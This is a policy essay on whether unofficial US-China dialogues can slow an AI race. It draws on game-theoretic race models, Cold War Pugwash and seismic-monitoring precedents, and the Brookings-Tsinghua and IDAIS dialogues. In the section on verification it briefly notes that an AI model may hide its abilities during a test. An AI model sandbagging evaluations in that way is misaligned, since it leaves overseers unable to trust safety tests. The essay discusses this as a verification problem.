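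Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is worth 4p on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3. A country that puts p at 0.5 expects 2 from care and 2.5 from rushing, so it rushes. If talks raise its estimate to 0.75, care is worth 3 and rushing 2.75, so it switches to care even though its technology and aims have not changed.

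Each country has to be reassured, and has to believe that the other is too. Suppose the Americans come to believe that China prefers to be careful, but know that China still puts the chance of American caution at 0.5. They should then expect China to rush, so they should rush too.

Katzke and Futerman give an example with similar logic. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling an ASI that it builds, so it sees a 10% risk of catastrophe from building one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as that catastrophe. It therefore builds. If better information lowered the 20% estimate to below 10%, it would hold back.

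Beliefs of this kind have driven real races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that this belief pushed the United States into a risky build-up. In 1961, when the United States had forty such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. It kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Correcting a false belief may not stop a race that it has already started, so talks meant to correct such beliefs probably need to happen early.

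Suppose one number in the table is different, and a country that rushes against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 3. Rushing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is greater than the 4p from care for every possible value of p. Even a country certain that its rival will be careful gets 5 from rushing and 4 from care. In this version, talks that change only a country's estimate of p don't change its best choice, which is to rush.

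### Which game the two countries are playing

Game theorists call the version with the 3 a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and the version with the 5 a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about whether talks can help is about which game better describes the United States and China.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a factor for how hostile the two are. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that does more of it loses security whatever its rival does. The paper's justification is that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while AI that pursues the wrong goals is a later one. Some officials may well think this way, but the formula was bound to favour rushing because it has no term for a disaster.

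Katzke and Futerman call the race to ASI a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does too, and it ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the table above. Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If the payoffs were realistic, it would take very little talking to prevent a race.

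Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the game can depend on how bad it would be to lose control of ASI, compared with how good it would be to win safely. In their model two states each choose between pausing, which is fully safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. Their formulas imply the following:

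- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each state races whatever the other does.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- Between those values, each state wants to pause only if the other does too.

Learning about a rival's intentions can change a state's choice only in the middle range, and nobody knows whether the two governments are in that range. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, but their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

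In this model, talks could also help by giving governments evidence about the danger of AI. Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, so this evidence could change the payoffs they act on. Suppose a government values rushing against a careful rival at 5 because it has ignored a one-in-four chance of a disaster worth 0. The correct value is 3.75, which is less than the 4 it would get if both were careful, so it's in a trust dilemma after all. New safety methods that slow development less would also make being careful more attractive.

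The game may differ by subject too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic scenarios, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This is only a classification, but it seems about right. Neither government is likely to give up a lead because the other side's participants in informal talks seemed sincere. But a developer might well accept a slow and expensive safety test if it expected its rivals to run the same one.

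### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

In the worked example, learning more about a rival helps. Two formal models of technology races show that it can also do harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

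Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, however strong the two are. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster.

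Even in this model, more information sometimes reduces the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. A government that feared extinction much more than defeat would have low enmity in this model, so the figures in the table are close to a worst case.

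Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up for a race between two states but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, a state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, m measures how decisive a small lead is. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state little, so even evenly matched rivals can be careful. When m is high, two states that discover they are level both cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar pattern in the space race. The United States gave its satellite programme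 low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later.

Guest and Williams, who compare the two models, point out that both make strong assumptions, such as that each competitor acts as a single rational decision maker. A more important limitation for Track II is that the information in both models is about capabilities. Neither model includes uncertainty about whether a rival intends to be careful, which talks would have to reduce in the worked example. The models are therefore a reason to keep participants from comparing who is ahead, but not from showing a rival how they test for danger. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend building trust between nations and warn that secrecy can get in the way.

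It is hard to say whether AI is now a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected low decisiveness in the early stages of a technology, and in 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Those views are less reassuring now that China's TC260 sees signs of AI systems helping to build better ones. If each generation speeds up the development of the next, a small lead could grow quickly, and disclosing capabilities would become more dangerous.

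### Why not leave it to governments

Official talks on AI have been slow. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because agreeing would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. The first official meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, identified areas for further work but produced no significant results.

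Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) attributes the poor result in Geneva to politics. Technology officials led the American delegation and wanted to discuss specific dangers. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation and treated the meeting as primarily about relations with Washington and secondarily about AI. It resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from export controls.

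This premise is weaker than it was in 2024, because the two governments agreed to a new round of AI talks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sullivan also thinks that Track II, though valuable, can't replace direct contact between governments. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024), Xu Yanzi, of a Washington think tank, and Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, accept the need for official talks but argue that unofficial ones can make them broader and deeper. They say diplomacy may move too slowly for AI, while people outside government can discuss new or sensitive subjects more flexibly. That argument holds even when official talks are going well, since diplomats acting under instructions can't easily discuss tentative ideas.

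### What unofficial talks can add

Unofficial talks might reduce risk in five ways, the most obvious of which is correcting misperceptions. An American who assumes that Chinese developers ignore loss of control may change her mind when a Chinese engineer explains how his team tests for it. Estimates of capability are harder to correct. Guest and Williams suspect that states tend to overestimate rivals, because security agencies assume the worst, but note that ChatGPT surprised many governments. Talks could even make overestimates worse if participants hint at impressive secret projects that nobody can check. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to catch this.

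Talks can also turn shared concern into common knowledge, meaning that each side is worried, knows that the other is worried, and knows that the other knows this. As the worked example shows, private reassurance on one side may not change either country's choice. This is a reason to issue a readout, even if doing so makes the talks somewhat less candid.

A third benefit of informal talks is that they can produce new options. Xu and Sun suggest that scientists from both countries could work on safety benchmarks and testing protocols, which are harder for delegations with fixed positions to design. But when they wrote in 2024, most participants in Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, who can agree that models need testing without being able to specify how to test them.

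Unofficial talks also let governments float ideas at little political risk. If the other side reacts badly, an official can say the idea came from a private citizen. One example is Sarah Beran's account of how Washington tested ways to restart military talks after 2022, though it also shows how close this practice can come to a back channel.

Finally, regular meetings give each side people to contact in a crisis, such as Xiao Qian's scenario in which a malfunction looks like an attack. A scientist who has known her foreign counterpart for years could call him and ask what was happening. He couldn't speak for his government and might not know the answer, as OpenAI at first didn't after the Hugging Face breach. Even so, hearing from someone trustworthy that the other side is still trying to find out could give officials a reason to wait.

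The main difficulty with this argument is that a country can give reassurances it doesn't mean. In the worked example, a country that intends to rush gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes. It therefore benefits from convincing the rival that it will be careful, and would offer the same reassurances as a country that meant them. Participants need evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed accounts of failed safety tests or binding rules on companies at home. Katzke and Futerman place more weight on formal verification, which unofficial participants can help design but only governments can set up.

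The Project Syndicate essay predicts that most work on specific AI problems will happen in unofficial talks, but it also says that few people in China now dare to contradict national policy. This limits what Chinese participants can say, though less so on technical questions, because an engineer can explain how a test works without criticising the Party.

### Whether the results reach people who decide

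The Project Syndicate essay claims that the main conclusions of Track II talks usually inform policy in both countries, but it offers little evidence. Its most concrete example is China's crackdown on fentanyl factories. Biden raised the issue with Xi, the leaders reached an agreement, and Track II dialogues and police cooperation followed. The unofficial talks helped carry out a decision that leaders had already made. That is useful, but the argument for AI dialogues also depends on talks influencing decisions before leaders make them. The Cold War scientists' meetings and the official agreements since 2024 are better tests of whether talks can do that.

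The people who need to hear the results also differ between the two countries. Sullivan notes that competing private companies drive American AI development, so briefing the White House may not change what developers do. In China, companies have less freedom to depart from national policy, and the results have to reach senior Party leaders. Roussel and colleagues add that American politicians have elections to win, which can lead them to make short-term choices against the country's long-term interest. A Track II briefing may persuade an official who can't act on it or who soon leaves office.

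### Concessions, delay and false comfort

Some American critics object to dialogue with China in general. Guest and Williams mention a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get Beijing to talk. China gave them reason to worry at the Geneva meeting, when it tried to bring export controls into a discussion of AI risk. Track II participants can't lift export controls or promise to, so they have much less to concede. Beijing could still set conditions for Chinese experts to attend, such as asking organisers to drop a topic. The organisers can refuse, but they risk losing the meeting.

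Former officials who favour talks say the United States gains information about China from them. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. According to Chow, she called this a matter of self-preservation and said that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. She was talking about official dialogue, but her point also applies to unofficial meetings. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send guarded participants.

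Another objection is that talks buy time for the country that is behind. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses for safety while the state behind it keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of risky technology races, gives a further reason to worry about a shrinking lead. In its model, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a dangerous technology only if it catches up.

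According to the Project Syndicate essay, many Chinese experts have the opposite suspicion, that American talk of AI risk is disingenuous or a way to lock China into second place. The risks seem distant to them, while export controls are hurting Chinese companies now. Both suspicions make more sense as objections to a one-sided pause than to a meeting, because neither country has to slow its AI development to take part in talks.

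The objection about false comfort is harder to answer. People who attend AI safety dialogues are probably more worried about safety than the average developer or official in their country. Suppose the true chance that the rival will be careful is 0.5, but after several friendly meetings a country puts it at 0.75. With the payoffs in the worked example, it then chooses care and gets 2 on average, when rushing would have given it 2.5. Participants can reduce this error by asking what their counterparts' government and companies have done, and giving less weight to what the counterparts themselves believe.

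Dialogue can also substitute for action. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that all the major players say they support "responsible AI" while the idea of a race leads them to delay or weaken concrete limits. That race would exist without any meetings. But the Project Syndicate essay notes that both governments want the rest of the world to see them talking, and a government under pressure to regulate could cite the dialogue as proof that it is acting. The danger is greater with official talks, which governments announce, than with private meetings that few voters have heard of.

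## What Cold War scientists' meetings achieved

Advocates of unofficial talks on AI often cite the Cold War, when scientists from rival countries met to discuss nuclear weapons. *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation*, a 2024 blog post from the American think tank New America, takes "loose inspiration" from the Pugwash Conferences, the best known of these meetings. According to Guest and colleagues, international networks of experts seem to have helped governments cooperate on nuclear arms control. If they are right, the Cold War is probably the best evidence that private talks can influence decision-makers.

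### Who met at Pugwash

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened humanity's survival, and called on scientists to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Four came from the Soviet Union, and China sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan.

*Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of historical studies, describes how this meeting grew into a series. A small committee chose whom to invite, including Western scientists with ties to government where possible. The conferences usually lasted three to five days. Participants presented papers, argued about them in private and published a statement at the end. By 1962, when 175 people attended the conference in London, working groups were a routine part of the programme. Back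 home, the scientists tried to pass what they had learned to officials.

The Soviet participants spoke partly for the Communist Party, which controlled who went, gave them directives beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Fabian Lüscher, one of the historians in Kraft and Sachse's volume, read the report that the Soviet delegation filed after a conference in Moscow in late 1960. In it, the delegates assured the Party that they had kept to its line, and complained that Americans such as the biochemist Paul Doty had repeatedly started arguments. Pugwash's public statements glossed over the quarrels.

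But the same ties gave Soviet scientists access to power. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has studied Pugwash in Soviet archives, calls this the "paradox of state strength". A Soviet physicist had less freedom to criticise his government than an American did, but a better chance of getting a report to its leaders. The Soviet foreign ministry preferred organisations more friendly to communism, but Evangelista found that Nikita Khrushchev overruled it after meeting and corresponding with the physicist Leo Szilard.

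### Why influence is hard to prove

Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive business in person or by telephone, partly because they feared spies. Many government papers on nuclear weapons are still classified, so much of what historians know comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Until the mid-1990s the main historian of Pugwash was Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. The Soviet reports have a similar bias, because delegates had to convince the Party that the meetings were worth attending.

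Even a reliable account of a meeting can't show what governments would have done without it. Kraft and Sachse call influence a "thorny question" and would rather study Pugwash as an institution in its own right. That is reasonable for historians, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether AI dialogues are worth having. Kraft and Sachse also suggest that Pugwash's long life is a sign that governments found it useful, but organisations can survive for decades because their members value them. Evangelista, commenting on the volume's other chapters, found many of them "curiously devoid" of discussion of Pugwash's impact on war and peace.

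Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, borrow a distinction between direct influence on policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. Indirect influence is nearly impossible to test, but direct influence should leave documents behind. The best evidence would be a meeting record containing an idea, a letter or memo passing it to an official, and a later government paper adopting it. Evidence that the government had previously rejected the idea or never considered it would strengthen the case. Praise from national leaders is much weaker evidence. Heads of state sent messages of support to Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, but doing so required no change in policy.

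### The 1963 test ban

Pugwash probably came closest to meeting this standard on nuclear testing. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, but in the early 1960s experts could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such inspections as a cover for spying. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", to reduce the number of inspections. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year.

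The idea of unmanned stations went from an unofficial Pugwash meeting in London to a letter between heads of government in about three months. A panel advising the US government had already recommended such stations in 1959, but the scientists in London seem to have contributed a version that senior Soviet colleagues had endorsed.

But the black boxes did not lead to an agreement. Washington wanted eight to ten inspections a year, and later seven, while Khrushchev believed the Americans had already hinted that they would settle for fewer. The misunderstanding apparently came partly from a private conversation between Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and the Soviet geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov, both of whom had attended Pugwash meetings. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because it did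 not cover underground tests, it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve for this treaty. Paul Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's volume, writes that Pugwash scientists actively helped bring it about. Evangelista gives more weight to the public, whose fear of radioactive fallout forced governments to respond while experts were still arguing about how harmful it was. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement, and Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, was carrying messages between them. The scientists probably helped keep a test ban under discussion, but it is hard to argue that the treaty depended on them.

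### The 1972 treaty on missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences each superpower could build against the other's missiles. The argument for these limits was that if one country builds a shield, its rival may build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it, and both end up spending more without being safer. Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary made the same case to him.

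The scientists kept talking, both at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown out of the 1960 conference in Moscow. The Soviet position had changed by 1972, when the two governments signed the treaty. Kraft and colleagues note that Evangelista highlights Pugwash's role in preparing the way for it. Bernd Kubbig, who has studied the treaty in detail, calls the scientists "icebreakers".

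This is plausible, since repeated meetings give people time to take in an unwelcome argument. Some participants were also well connected. Henry Kissinger, who attended Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, was President Nixon's national security adviser when the treaty was negotiated. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds during those eight years. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly. In 1969 the United States also decided to build its own system, which gave the Soviet Union more to gain from a limit on both sides. Its leaders had also heard the argument directly from the American government.

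The best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations would be Soviet papers in which advisers used the scientists' arguments while the policy was changing. Evangelista found a 1972 draft report in the Academy of Sciences archive that reviewed 15 years of Pugwash, but it was a self-assessment.

The debate over missile defence also weakens a common explanation of why such meetings succeed. Guest and colleagues describe the networks that helped with arms control as "epistemic communities", cross-border groups of experts who share knowledge of a problem and can advise governments on it. Evangelista has argued since 1995 that Pugwash was not one, because its scientists often disagreed and governments did not treat their advice as authoritative. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior scientists in the wartime atomic bomb project, took opposite sides on missile defence and the test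 ban, so a government could listen to whichever of them supported its policy. Governments could do the same with AI experts who disagree about loss of control.

### Money, suspicion and officials who stayed away

Pugwash had a reputation problem in the United States almost from the start. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, hosted the first conference on his estate and paid for the first, second and fifth. He was also a friend of Khrushchev and publicly called for cooperation with the Soviet Union. Many Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet. This made it harder for Pugwash to present itself as neutral, so its leaders cut their ties with him. They then had to operate on what Rotblat called a "shoestring" budget. Other American funders were also wary of Pugwash and funded less controversial causes instead.

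Suspicion of the conferences continued after they gave up Eaton's money. A Senate report under Thomas Dodd called them "communist conclaves" and described the American participants as dupes of the Soviets. Rubinson finds that the report did surprisingly little damage at first, because the incoming Kennedy administration was more sympathetic. The Johnson administration was less so, and in 1964 its national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the presidential greeting that earlier conferences had received. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later admitted that he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual at the 1965 conference because he felt that Washington was testing the group.

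Feld's remark suggests that American scientists, like the Soviet delegates, adjusted what they said to please their government. The Americans had no orders to follow, but they knew that officials might stop listening to them.

Pugwash caused some of the damage itself. From 1963 its working groups took on the division of Germany and the removal of nuclear weapons from central Europe, subjects on which physicists had no special knowledge. Some of their reports strongly criticised the Western powers, which angered officials in Washington and Bonn. An AI dialogue could make the same mistake by moving from how to test models to who is to blame for export controls.

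### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The project with the clearest physical result came in 1986 and had little to do with a conference statement. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Soviet site. The Soviet Union had never before let Americans place instruments there. Stations around the test site in Nevada followed.

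The Soviet government had stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a ban. The monitoring stations could not settle that dispute, but they showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitoring on its territory. They also gave scientists data on how well seismic waves travel through the region's rock, which affects how small an explosion a distant station can detect.

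This case is easier to assess than Pugwash because the evidence that the stations existed doesn't depend on participants' memories. The private group's contribution is also fairly clear, since the US government opposed a test ban and was unlikely to make the same offer. But the project depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted a ban and could benefit from looking open. The United States never joined the Soviet moratorium, and when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the American team had to switch off its instruments during the explosions.

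In 1988 official American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for verifying an older treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The NRDC project probably made such access easier to imagine. But the governments also had their own reasons for wanting access, and the American side favoured a different measuring technique, so the order of events doesn't prove that the private project led to the official one.

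### American and Chinese scientists

Pugwash is a poor precedent for talks with China, because China was absent for most of the relevant period. Zhou attended four of the early conferences, but after the 1960 meeting in Moscow the Chinese government sent no scientists until 1985. China tested its first nuclear weapon during this absence, in 1964. Zhou still kept in touch with foreign colleagues, and the historian Gordon Barrett argues in Kraft and Sachse's volume that Pugwash helped to avoid and resolve conflicts involving China despite the absence. Evangelista is more skeptical, and says that China's decades away were hardly an endorsement of Pugwash's expertise.

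A closer precedent is the US National Academy of Sciences' talks with Chinese scientists. The academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1981, began a separate dialogue in 1988 with Chinese arms control specialists, some of them from China's nuclear weapons programme. The two groups met repeatedly over the following decades, through several crises in official relations.

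The most tangible joint product of twenty years of meetings is a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese, published in 2008. It is useful because a negotiator who uses a word such as "deterrence" needs to know how the other side understands it. People discussing AI face the same problem with *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The talks also gave Chinese weapons scientists regular practice in discussing arms control with foreigners at a time when China had few specialists in the subject.

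It is much harder to show that the talks changed policy. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and participants in the dialogue may have helped Chinese officials understand the technical issues. But China had just finished a series of tests and was under diplomatic pressure to sign. The United States and China have never concluded a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals.

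Such contacts can collapse quickly. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on arms control and the protection of nuclear materials. The programme ended after a congressional committee reported in 1999 that China had stolen American weapons designs. The committee's claims were disputed, but few American laboratories could have continued amid such suspicion. AI dialogues face the same danger, since Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

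### What carries over to AI

The Cold War cases support a fairly modest argument for AI talks. Scientists from rival countries can work together on a narrow technical problem, and governments sometimes use the result when they already want an agreement. Participants with close ties to a government can still be useful, and those ties may help an idea reach its leaders. Organisers also need funding that neither side can easily dismiss as partisan.

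An important difference between the Cold War meetings and a dialogue on AI is who has the technical knowledge. In the 1950s many of the physicists who had designed nuclear bombs were back at universities, and the governments that scientists could try to persuade owned the bombs. Today private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and an outside academic may know little about how an unreleased model behaves. A dialogue therefore needs people from companies, who have trade secrets to protect and commercial interests of their own. But a company can adopt a better safety test without waiting for a treaty.

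AI is also much harder to measure than nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests. In 1989, scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Union used a radiation detector to confirm that a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea was carrying a nuclear warhead. There is no equivalent instrument for AI. A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and what the model can do depends partly on the tools and instructions it receives. A model may also hide its abilities during a test. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they couldn't tell from the count how dangerous or well controlled the resulting system is.

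The speed of change is another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the test ban, and eight between the presentation in India and the treaty on missile defences, but the physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same throughout. A new AI model can behave quite differently from one released a few months earlier, as the British tests of OpenAI's models showed. Scientists who meet once a year may be discussing systems that companies have already replaced. AI dialogues probably need more frequent contact than Pugwash had, and should work on testing methods that can outlast a particular model.

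Cooperation on AI may be easier in one respect, because neither the United States nor China wants AI agents that nobody controls. Most nuclear diplomacy dealt with weapons that rival governments pointed at each other and relied on for their security. This shared interest helps only if scientists can separate accidents involving uncontrolled agents from the military uses of AI that both governments want to keep.

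## The dialogues now running and who takes part

The two best-documented dialogues on AI cover largely different risks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed military AI since October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which scientists started in October 2023, deal with AI systems that escape human control or help people cause mass harm.

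In its spring 2024 survey of AI safety in China, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of them on the safety of frontier models. Some of the eight may have stopped since then, new ones have started, and the survey could not have included any dialogues whose existence was secret.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

Teams from Brookings and Tsinghua's centre first met for a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. People from Brookings had proposed it to the centre's chair, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, after the centre held a session on AI at its annual World Peace Forum that July. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a January 2025 event transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). By then the teams had met 11 times, in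 third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, had led the American team for about two years.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each country built up military AI because it saw the other doing so. Washington and Beijing had few ways to explain their intentions to each other. He also hoped any norms the two countries worked out would spread to others, as he thinks nuclear norms did.

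Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos explaining how it understood the subject. Meserole considers the memos on AI's "failure modes", or the ways it can go wrong, the most valuable. They showed each team that the other understood the dangers, which removed one reason to expect the other to rush, but they could not show that either country's armed forces were being careful.

The two sides also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which, for example, an AI-enabled weapon fires by accident. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so that participants would treat it as a shared problem. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider thought the differences between their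 choices revealed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster but would also create uncertainty that could escalate a conflict.

The dialogue's main publication is a glossary, which appeared in August 2024. The teams had found early on that they lacked shared definitions, and Xiao says a joint glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers encouraged them to write one. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the first six terms, including lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. The teams discussed these six in Munich in February 2024. They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published and explained them to each other, without trying to agree on a single definition of each term.

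The value of the terminology exercise probably lies in the explanations, since anyone could compare the two sides' official definitions without meeting in Munich. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control" it was looking for the reasons behind each side's definition. These reasons are mostly known only to the people who took part.

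The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024.

They disagreed more about AGI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products. The second explanation may already be out of date, since the heads of some leading Chinese AI companies now discuss AGI in public.

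Meserole said the group published nothing for the first few years, which took pressure off the conversation, though Fu and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, did publish a joint essay about reducing AI risks in the magazine Noema in December 2020. The meetings have stayed private, so outsiders depend largely on the organisers' accounts of them. Xiao thinks the dialogue achieved its original aim of building understanding among experts, but admits that political tension limited its progress. Each new round of sanctions made the talks harder.

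The dialogue was still running in the summer of 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing while others make sudden progress. R. David Edelman, another American participant, says the talks rest on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. Both men name AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists or criminals as pressing shared concerns. These concerns bring the military dialogue closer to the subjects the scientists discuss.

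### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises the series. It began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, says the forum takes no money from AI companies.

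At each meeting the scientists spend a few days on a subject and sign a public statement. There have been five so far:

| Meeting | Date and venue | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023, Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
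| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford signatories met just before the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, and their statement was more specific than the governments' declaration. They wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to register the most capable models.

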